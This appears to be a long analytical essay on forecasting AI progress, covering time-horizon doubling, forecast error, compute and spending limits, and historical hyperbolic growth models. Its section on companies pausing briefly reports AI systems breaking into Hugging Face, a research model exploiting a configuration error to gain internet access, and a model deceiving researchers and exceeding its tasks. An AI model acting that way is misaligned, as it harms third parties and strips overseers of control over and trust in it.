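*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that doubling times must shorten at some point, mainly because some AI will eventually outperform humans at tasks of every length. That AI's horizon would be infinite, and exponential growth never reaches infinity. It would also be odd for an AI that could reliably do ten-year projects to need four more doublings before it could manage a 160-year one, since skills such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes presumably carry over.

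This is a reasonable argument about where the trend ends up, but it doesn't establish when doubling times start to shrink. Horizons could double at a steady rate for years and then jump. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, favors shrinking doubling times on theoretical grounds but was reluctant to count the faster growth since 2024 as evidence for them. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, and nobody expects those to grow faster than exponentially. He thought it more likely that growth sped up because companies had rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), which they couldn't keep doing at the same pace.

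The assumption moves the group's forecasts by years. Its headline milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 settings, the model's date for this was 2029. When he changed only the growth curve, to a pure exponential, the date moved to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months, the exponential gave 2030. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, the forecast for a similar milestone was January 2027 with shrinking doublings and September 2028 without them.

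Shrinking doublings also make the finish line matter less. In a comment on AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, worked out why his date was later than Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo thought an automated coder would need an 80 percent horizon of one year, and Lifland thought 125 years. That is a difference of seven doublings, but AI Futures Project's model gets through them in only 14 months. At a steady 4.5 months each they would take 31. (Some of the time saved comes from a separate part of the model, in which AI speeds up research.)

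By August 2026 the group had stopped relying mainly on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists the dispute over shrinking doubling times and the uncertainty about which horizon an automated coder needs among the method's "huge weaknesses". The forecasters now give most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today and 20 for an automated coder, and that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes that quantity 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the last, it would take 18 months, so the shape of the curve matters much less over so few doublings.

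But the result depends heavily on the starting point. Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04, the low end of METR's results, as roughly a lower bound. Starting there, the same calculation gives 44 months instead of 21. The evidence for higher uplifts comes largely from surveys of AI company staff, who may well overestimate how much AI helps them.

### How forecast errors grow with distance

Even a forecaster who has the right shape will miss, because a trend has random shocks and its slope is only an estimate. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived the size of the error to expect and checked it against the costs of 53 technologies. They model the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

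y(next year) = y(this year) + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, and K is the standard deviation of the shocks. Each shock shifts the series permanently. METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithms. In that fit, a model above the line doesn't make the next one any more likely to be above it.

Suppose we estimate the drift as the average of the last m yearly changes and forecast t years ahead. Two errors build up. The t shocks still to come have a total variance of K²t. Our estimate of the drift has a variance of K²/m, and since we apply the same mistaken drift every year for t years, it contributes K²t²/m. Altogether:

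variance of the error = K² · (t + t²/m)

The second part grows faster, and the two are equal when t = m. So when a forecast reaches further ahead than the data go back, most of its expected error comes from the slope.

For transistors, for example, Farmer and Lafond give a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. That drift means the cost halves about every 17 months. For a forecast 10 years ahead based on 20 years of past changes, the formula gives 10 + 100/20 = 15, so the standard deviation is 0.24 × √15 = 0.93. The central forecast is a 148-fold fall in cost. The 95 percent range is 1.96 standard deviations either side, a factor of 6.2, so it runs from a 24-fold fall to one of about 920-fold. The cost could therefore reach the predicted level about 3.6 years early or late.

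| Years ahead | 95% range with 20 past changes | 95% range with 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.6 either way | 1.7 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 13 |
| 20 | 20 | 110 |

These ranges are a little too narrow because they treat K as known. Allowing for an estimated K multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), a formula that applies only when there are more than three past changes. Shocks also tend to come in runs, with one bad year following another, which widens the errors further.

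To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from various past dates, looking up to 20 years ahead and using only five yearly changes for each. The errors grew with distance much as the version that allows for runs of shocks predicts. But they had first dropped 13 technologies that showed no significant improvement over the whole period, including nuclear power, which got more expensive. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which technologies to leave out. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), forecast costs from cumulative production instead of time, which improved the forecasts only slightly. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction.

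AI trends are harder to extrapolate than transistor trends. METR's time horizons cover about six years up to 2025, so in any forecast more than six years ahead, error in the estimated slope would contribute more to the forecast error than future shocks would. The trend since 2024 covers about two years, which gives too few yearly changes to use the formula with an estimated K. Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, and time horizons have grown faster than any of their 53 technologies improved.

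In the random-walk model, the estimated drift is just the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years, so the choice of starting year can change it a lot. A fitted line uses all the points but has the same weakness. Here is what METR's three doubling times imply if we start from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, counting a month as 167 working hours and a year as 2,000:

| Trend fitted to data from | Doubling time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
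|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | October 2033 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | spring 2031 |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | August 2029 |

Changing the starting year moves the first date by 13 months and the second by more than four years. A twofold error in Opus 4.6's horizon would shift them by only three to six and a half months. The best starting year depends on why growth sped up around 2024 and whether that cause will last, and nobody can determine either from the horizons alone.

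## What makes a technology trend slow down or speed up

A capability trend stays steady only as long as whatever drives it does. The simplest way to write this is

growth of capability = return to inputs × growth of inputs

The return is the percentage gain in capability from a 1 percent increase in input, with the growth rates of both measured logarithmically. If the return is 0.5 and compute doubles every six months, capability doubles every year.

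The trend speeds up or slows down if inputs grow at a different rate, if the return on them changes, or if developers find a new input. Slower input growth is the easiest of these to foresee. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* points out that exponential growth in compute, staff and investment gets exponentially harder to sustain and soon becomes impossible, although it found no sign of a slowdown yet.

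### If compute grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A · C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, so A · C is effective compute. In the second equation, algorithmic progress depends on E, the compute researchers use for experiments. If β is positive, ideas get harder to find as A rises.

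Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That ratio can only hold steady if A grows λ/β times as fast as E, and because compute has been growing so quickly, A gets close to this rate within months. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, then

growth of Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · growth of compute

where ε is the return to effective compute. Compute therefore counts twice, once for training and once through the experiments that improve algorithms. If its growth rate halves, so does the growth rate of the time horizon.

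Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454 and algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year. With training compute growing 4.5-fold a year, their equations give:

| Case | Compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | 4.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 202 days |
| Compute growth rate halves, algorithms not yet affected | 2.1-fold | 3.5-fold | 278 days |
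| Algorithms have slowed as well | 2.1-fold | 1.9-fold | 404 days |

(The first row is close to METR's 196 days because they derived the figure for algorithms from METR's trend.)

The forecast uses OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those projections, a 50 percent horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 percent horizon of one month arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If growth halves, a milestone that was due one year after the slowdown arrives one year late, and one that was due four years after it arrives four years late.

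The forecast requires ε to stay constant as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. On logarithmic axes, time horizon rose with compute in nearly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off a little at the highest levels of compute. A curve that allows for diminishing returns fitted slightly better, and it predicts a seven-year delay in reaching a one-week horizon instead of a two-year delay.

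METR's original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder slowdown from limits on compute, with companies partly making up for it by investing more in algorithms. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, companies can't make up for it this way, because better algorithms require more compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, and halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent.

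The model also leaves out AI that does research itself, and newer evidence counts against this omission. Progress at Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80 percent of that speed-up to the use of AI, though it stresses that this figure is uncertain. The model's dates are also outdated, since even METR's slowest trend now reaches one month in early 2028. The size of the delays is still informative, provided that compute remains the main constraint on research.

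### When spending would outgrow the economy

Growth in AI spending has to slow eventually, because the spending is growing much faster than the economy that pays for it. Tom's Hardware (2026), using figures compiled by the Financial Times, reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025. These figures include some spending unrelated to AI.

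AI revenue is smaller but growing faster. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both reports rest on unnamed sources, and neither figure is audited. Both figures are also run rates, which scale up a short period of sales to a full year instead of measuring a year's revenue. Better figures for Anthropic should follow its stock market listing, which was days away when Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) came out in November.

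Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized 8-fold in early 2026. Suppose that US GDP is $32 trillion and grows by 5 percent a year in current dollars. If a quantity starts at S and grows by a factor of G each year, it overtakes GDP after

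T = ln(32 trillion / S) / ln(G / 1.05) years

| Quantity | Start (S) | Growth per year (G) | Exceeds US GDP in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, four companies | $725 billion | 1.77-fold | 2034 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $135 billion | 3.2-fold | 2031 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $135 billion | 4.7-fold | 2030 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic revenue | $135 billion | 8-fold | 2029 |

The weak sourcing hardly affects these dates. If the true revenue were half as large, the crossing would come only four to seven months later. Faster economic growth wouldn't delay the dates much either. Even if GDP grew by 30 percent a year from now on, capital spending would overtake it before 2040.

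Revenue and GDP aren't strictly comparable, since GDP counts only the value added at each stage of production, and these companies also sell abroad. But growth would reach its limits well before revenue equaled GDP. All US investment, from housing to factories, is about a fifth of GDP, and the four companies' spending would pass that share in 2031 at its present growth rate. AI spending can therefore probably keep growing at this rate for less than five years, though we can't tell from this calculation whether growth will slow gradually or stop suddenly.

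Todd's figures also show how the growth of a total can speed up while each part grows at a steady rate. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. If OpenAI's revenue starts ten times as large as Anthropic's, and the two grow steadily at 3.5-fold and 10-fold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second, 6.4-fold in the third and 8-fold in the fourth. A chart of the total would look faster than exponential, but its growth could never exceed 10-fold a year. Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep up its pace once it earns most of the revenue.

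### Power and memory chips

Electricity, as well as money, constrains the growth of compute. At about 946 megawatts, Colossus 2 is the largest data center in operation in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. If compute grows 4-fold a year and chips do 40 percent more work per watt each year, the power needed grows 2.9-fold a year. At that rate, a site starting at that size would need about 180 gigawatts after five years, more than a third of the average output of all US power plants. Developers can spread a training run over several sites, but that doesn't reduce the total power needed.

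Memory is another bottleneck. An AI chip can only calculate as fast as it receives data, so it needs large amounts of very fast memory next to it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory, and a new factory takes years to build. If every chip needs a fixed amount of memory, the number of working chips can't grow faster than the memory supply for long. A shortage also raises prices, so a dollar buys less compute. The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues assumes that the compute a dollar buys will keep growing at its 2018–2025 rate, so a lasting shortage would lengthen the delays they predict.

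Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI forecast that longer construction lead times will slow the growth of compute. If compute is to grow 4-fold a year and a data center takes two years to build, a company has to order 16 times its present capacity now. If construction takes three years, it has to order 64 times its present capacity and commit the money before it knows whether customers will want the result.

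None of this had clearly slowed progress by late 2026. Infobae reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic that algorithms, compute or data would pose a major obstacle over the next 12 months. But METR has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

### The speed-up of 2024

Trends can also speed up. Growth in Epoch AI's capabilities index nearly doubled in April 2024, from about 8 points a year, according to *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024.

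The usual explanation for the speed-up in AI capabilities is the arrival of reasoning models. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. To test this explanation, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each of four data series and checked how well they predicted later models, mainly over the next six months. On three of the series, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

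Epoch's index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests all showed a speed-up. The fourth series, based on a benchmark called WeirdML, did not. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies haven't trained for. But it also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change. The other three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works well because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

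The timing fits less well. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of faster progress to February or March 2024, about half a year before o1-preview, and several models without built-in reasoning are on the faster trend. With so few models, nobody can date a break precisely, and companies began using more reinforcement learning and more run-time compute within the same few months. Epoch AI acknowledges that its split between reasoning models and other models isn't clean. Its comparison of the two trend lines may also exaggerate the contrast, because companies put less effort into other models once reasoning models had taken the lead.

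Reasoning could plausibly speed up AI progress because it gives developers a new input to increase, the compute a model uses while answering. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces 10 to 20 times as much text when it uses extended thinking. The first 20-fold increase was fairly cheap, but a second would require 400 times the original amount of text.

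Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Suppose it starts at 1 percent of a company's training compute and grows 10-fold a year while the total grows 4-fold. After five years it makes up the whole total, and from then on it can grow only 4-fold a year. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* therefore predicted that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By autumn 2026 there was little sign of a slowdown. Epoch AI found that its index was still rising steadily, and METR's plausible range for the pace at Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, excludes a slowdown. Either the limit is further away than expected, or AI's contribution to research has hidden its effect.

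### Jumps above the trend

The speed-up of 2024 mainly changed the slope, but a technology can also leap far above its trend in one step. The research group AI Impacts searched history for such leaps in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020. It measured each leap by how many years early it came:

size of jump = (progress made / past rate of progress) − years elapsed

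For example, suppose a measure had been rising by 2 a year and then rose from 600 to 800 in five years. That is 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump large if it exceeded 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology. Twenty of them had at least one jump equal to more than 10 years of progress at the earlier rate, and 12 had at least one large, robust jump. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps. Nuclear weapons, for instance, put the energy released per weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these frequencies as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

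Many famous inventions didn't put a technology 10 years ahead of its previous trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the current wave of AI, didn't do so for error rates, and chess programs' ratings showed no jump of that size between 1984 and 2018. Even nuclear weapons didn't clearly make explosives more cost-effective.

Whether a point counts as a jump depends on the curve fitted to the earlier data. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if they were growing hyperbolically. The method also suits slow trends better than fast ones. At METR's doubling time of 196 days, a 10-year jump would make the time horizon about 400,000 times as long. A sudden tenfold rise would count as less than two years of progress, so an AI model could surprise everyone in the field without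 qualifying as a discontinuity.

The study found several lasting changes of slope, which are a closer parallel to AI in 2024. The doubling time of book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year until a new material appeared in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year after that.

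### When companies decide to stop

Developers can also slow a trend on purpose, as OpenAI did in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused for two weeks its reinforcement learning on models meant for release and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

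The second pause began in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

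OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, according to Bloomberg.

These interruptions were too short to show up in the data. At a doubling time of 131 days, an 11-day halt in all progress would leave the time horizon 6 percent shorter than it would have been, and a 25-day halt would leave it 12 percent shorter. Both differences are well within METR's error bars. A one-year halt would leave it about one-seventh as long, which would be obvious in the data.

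New safeguards can also require extra compute for as long as they run. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the compute needed to run the models it covers. Even if that increase applied to all of the company's compute, it would be a one-time loss equal to about seven weeks of growth at fourfold a year, and the later growth rate would be unchanged.

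A chart based on release dates can also show a slowdown that didn't happen, because it leaves out models that companies decide not to release. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra by September, whether or not the public could use it. Nor does a call for a slowdown show that development has slowed. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on 12 September, in the middle of the METR study that found the company speeding up.

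## Extrapolating the long history of economic growth

METR's time-horizon data cover only a few years, but estimates of world population go back thousands of years. Several forecasters have extrapolated these population estimates, or estimates of output based on them, into the future. The best-known of the resulting curves reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

### A forecast that expired in 2026

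Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The typical gap between the formula and the estimates was about 7 percent, and the authors gave the final date a margin of 5.5 years either way. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the curve is almost exactly the hyperbola dy/dt = a·y², and each doubling takes half of the time left. (The paper gives 44.5 percent, but its own equations yield 50.)

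Biologists commonly assume that crowding slows a population's growth, producing a logistic curve. This assumption works for fruit flies in milk bottles. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate, so a larger population can cooperate better against nature and its growth rate should rise with its size.

| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
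|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The actual figures up to 1990 come from Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and the later ones are rounded United Nations estimates.

The formula's population predictions were too low for three decades. In 1970 the world had 13 percent more people than predicted. Umpleby lists a follow-up in *Science* from September 1987 titled *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that population was still above the prediction in 1994.

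But population growth had been too slow to match the formula since about 1980, when the formula began to require a rate above the 1968 peak of 2.1 percent. Population was so far above the curve by then that the curve did not catch up until the mid-1990s. Anyone who compared only the number of people with the forecast would have noticed the failure about 15 years late. Even *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, which uses data up to 2000, describes the peak in the growth rate as possibly "preliminary". One day before its singularity, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land.

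The margin of 5.5 years was too narrow because it allowed for scatter around the curve but not for the curve itself being wrong. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, a curve with an exponent of 1.17 and a singularity around 2100 also fits the population data reasonably well. The original formula also fails when extended backward. It puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began, as the paper that introduced it pointed out.

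Their forecast was conditional on population continuing to grow as it had for two thousand years. They wanted people to prevent the predicted outcome by having fewer children, an average of just over two per family.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer gives the speed-up an economic explanation. He starts with output from a fixed amount of land:

Y = A · P^α

A is technology, P is population and α is now the weight of labour, which leaves 1 − α for land. With more people on the same land, each produces less. Kremer assumes, as Thomas Malthus did, that population rises whenever income per person is above some subsistence level s and falls whenever it is below. Population therefore settles where Y/P = s, which means

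P = (A/s)^(1/(1−α))

If land has a weight of one third, which Kremer considers a generous estimate, technology that is 1 percent better supports 3 percent more people at the same income.

Technology in turn depends on population. One person's use of an invention leaves no less of it for anyone else, so inventing something costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If everyone has the same chance of a useful idea, then

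growth rate of A = c · P

where c is the contribution of each person. Putting the two halves together gives

growth rate of P = c/(1−α) · P

This is a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, those ideas raise output, and higher output feeds more people. The growth rate is proportional to population, so the result is a hyperbola like von Foerster's.

Kremer's data allow a simple check. If the model were exactly right, the last column of this table would be constant:

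| Year | Population | Growth per year afterwards | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 170 million | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 1500 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.6% |
| 1750 | 720 million | 0.45% | 0.6% |
| 1900 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.5% |
| 1960 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1980 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 0.4% |

From 1500 to 1960, the annual population growth rate per billion people was roughly constant at 0.6 percent, except during shocks such as the Thirty Years' War and the collapse of the Ming dynasty, when population didn't grow at all. With land's weight in production at one third, this implies that a billion people improve technology by about 0.2 percent a year.

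Many other things rose over the same centuries, so a world total can't show that population caused the growth. Kremer therefore also compares societies that had no contact with one another, and finds that those that started with more people later had faster growth in both technology and population. Modern countries can't be compared this way because ideas cross borders. In his example, Belgium has fewer people than Zaire but can use inventions from everywhere.

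The loop broke when higher output stopped leading to faster population growth. In a fuller version of Kremer's model, population takes time to respond to higher income. Once technology improves faster than population can grow, income per person starts to rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, so population growth eventually falls. Demographers call the shift from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition. In the model, accelerating growth causes this transition, which then ends the acceleration.

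People still have ideas after the transition, but more output no longer means more people. Kremer discusses a version of the research equation by Charles Jones that shows what happens then:

growth rate of A = c · P / A^(1−φ)

With φ below 1, a given number of people improve technology by a smaller percentage the more advanced it already is. Growth can still be faster than exponential as long as output determines population. But if population grows at a fixed rate n regardless of output, the growth rate of technology settles at n/(1−φ). With n at 1 percent and φ at 0.5, for example, technology grows by 2 percent a year. Population growth then sustains technological growth without speeding it up, which would explain why the leading economies grow no faster than in 1900 even though the world has several times as many people. The model also implies that growth will slow if population levels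 off.

### Roodman's model of world output

Population stopped following its curve, but growth in total output could still accelerate if output per person rose fast enough. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* fits a hyperbolic curve to world GDP from year 1 to 1973 that accounts for 99.86 percent of the variation. Roodman also models output, because he thinks it reflects the world's capacity to innovate better than population does. In 1990 dollars, his data run from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people living on $400 a year each) to $73.6 trillion in 2019.

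In his model the growth rate depends on the level of output, much as in the family dy/dt = y^(1+e), but random shocks constantly push output up or down. Each shock affects later growth, so a plague or a lucky invention can shift the path by centuries. In one of his simulated histories output explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't by 5000 CE.

Without the shocks, Roodman's best-fitting curve rises from about $500 trillion ten years before its singularity to $30.7 quadrillion one year before. That implies an e of about 0.56, so each doubling takes about 68 percent as long as the last.

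Infinite output remained nearly inevitable in Roodman's model even after he added randomness, which he had hoped would make it only a possibility. When he starts 10,000 simulated paths in 2019, the median date of the singularity is 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way. The calculated chance of never reaching one is less than 1 in 10^69. That figure is meaningful only if the equation is exactly right, and Roodman notes that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure.

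He also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and predicting the next point. If the model were right, actual output would be equally likely to fall at any percentile of the predicted range. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and the four points since 1990 were all low. The Industrial Revolution was too abrupt for the model, and recent growth has been too slow and too steady.

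On the best-fitting curve, the doubling of world output that ended in 2019 should have taken about 13 years, but it took 19. If we keep Roodman's e and start in 2000 with that 19-year doubling, the rule T/(1 − r) for shrinking doublings puts the singularity at about 2060 instead of 2047. Output in 2019 was within about 10 percent of the curve, so the model looked far more accurate on the level than on the growth rate, as von Foerster's did in the 1980s.

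Roodman defends the model by arguing that it is closely related to standard growth theory. Suppose an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If it doubles all four, output rises fourfold, because the other inputs double and better technology makes each unit of them twice as productive. If it then reinvests the same share of this larger output, each of the four triples and output rises ninefold, to 36. Standard models avoid such explosive growth by assuming that technology and labour grow at rates that don't depend on output.

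This argument is good for technology, since richer societies spend more on research, but weaker for labour. Reinvestment in Roodman's example includes raising more people, and since the demographic transition, higher output has not led people to have more children. He fitted his curve mostly to earlier centuries, when it did.

Roodman doesn't take the date literally. When he added natural resources that the economy uses up, his model produced a collapse instead of an explosion. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2026) still gives a median of 2047 and contrasts this with the conventional expectation that growth will slow to 2.5 percent a year or less. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

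### How far to trust the ancient numbers

Estimates of world output before about 1800 are mainly population estimates multiplied by a constant income, because most people lived close to subsistence. The population figures rest on a few sources, such as Chinese and Roman censuses, and a lot of inference. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled the most widely used set, acknowledged that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky." Different authors' figures often agree, but the economic historian Brad DeLong warns in a paper on Equitable Growth's website that this doesn't make them correct.

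Kremer replies that, despite the errors, there can be little doubt that population growth has sped up over human history. In his table, population rose 3.6-fold between year 1 and 1700. If it had always grown at that rate, only about 93,000 people would have been alive in 10,000 BCE, so the usual estimate of 4 million would have to be 43 times too high.

A much smaller error in the middle of the series would do the same. If the population in year 1 was 294 million instead of 170 million, the average growth rate from then to 1700 was the same as before. An error of that size seems quite possible to me, since most of the world had no census then. The later acceleration doesn't depend on such guesses, because population grew fivefold between 1700 and 1960, a period less than a sixth as long as the one from year 1 to 1700.

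The data firmly support a large acceleration at some point, but they are too poor to show that it was gradual. The date of the singularity, when extrapolated output becomes infinite, is just as uncertain. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated hyperbolic growth from different periods and got a date around 2100 using growth between 500 and 1000 CE, but one in the late twentieth century using growth between 1300 and 1950.

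### Hanson's growth modes

As *A note on historical economic growth* observes, the same history could come from continuous acceleration or from a new mode of growth replacing an older and slower one. The economist Robin Hanson took the second view. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, describes world output over two million years as a few exponentials in succession. He combines an old mode x and a new mode y with the formula

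output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is the sum of the two. A larger a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson's fit gives an a of 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which competed for the same land and labour, and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry, which helped each other.

| Mode | Doubling time | Begins to dominate | Faster than the previous mode by |
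|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 140-fold |

Hanson estimates the next mode by assuming that it will speed up growth as much as one of the earlier transitions did. Dividing 6.3 years by each of the three ratios gives a doubling time of 2.1, 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. He calls this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

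The precision is misleading. One of the three ratios compares human population with animal brain size, which isn't economic growth, so only two cases remain. Hanson also fitted a plain sum of four exponentials, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Its average error is 1.8 percent, against 1.7 percent for the version in the table, but applying the same procedure to it gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. Two fits with nearly equal errors on the same data give next doubling times ranging from nine days to four years.

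The timing of the next transition is even less certain. If the industrial mode multiplies output by as much as the hunting or farming mode did before it ended, the transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Counting how often each mode doubled while it was dominant gives 2067 or 2075, and using brain growth as the guide gives 2120.

Hanson tested his models using only data up to 1900. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he prefers predicted only 22-fold, mainly because it put the industrial mode's takeover in 2060. With the later data included, that version makes the two modes equally large in 2020, when the growth rate would be the average of theirs and the world economy would double about every 12.5 years. Actual growth has been much slower, so Hanson's model, like Roodman's, predicted a speed-up after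 2000 that didn't happen. In the later revision, Hanson (2000) says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

Hanson's account explains how rapid growth in one small part of the economy might matter. The number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years in 1750, when world output took about a century to double, and output later grew at a similar pace. But Hanson says most fast-growing activities slow down as the size of the whole economy limits them, and very few transform it. A short doubling time is therefore not enough to identify the next growth mode in advance.

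### Steady growth or acceleration

Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that the demographic transition can explain both the steady growth of the leading economies over the past 150 years and the acceleration of world output over the past 10,000 years. In this account, growth sped up as long as output could increase labour as well as capital and technology, and became steady once people stopped having larger families as their incomes rose.

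Growth over the past two centuries is therefore a reasonable basis for forecasting steady growth over the next few decades, provided that human population still limits how quickly new ideas arrive. We can't use it to predict what would happen if AI took over people's role in research.

The longer record justifies giving some probability to another large acceleration, even for someone who trusts none of the models. Davidson's report for Coefficient Giving calls this an "ignorance perspective". But the record doesn't establish a date or a new growth rate, since curves that fit the past well have given singularity dates of 2026, 2047 and 2100. It also doesn't show that AI in particular would restart the feedback loop. That depends on how much research AI can do, and on whether more output would lead to more AI as it once led to more people.

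## From tasks done by AI to GDP

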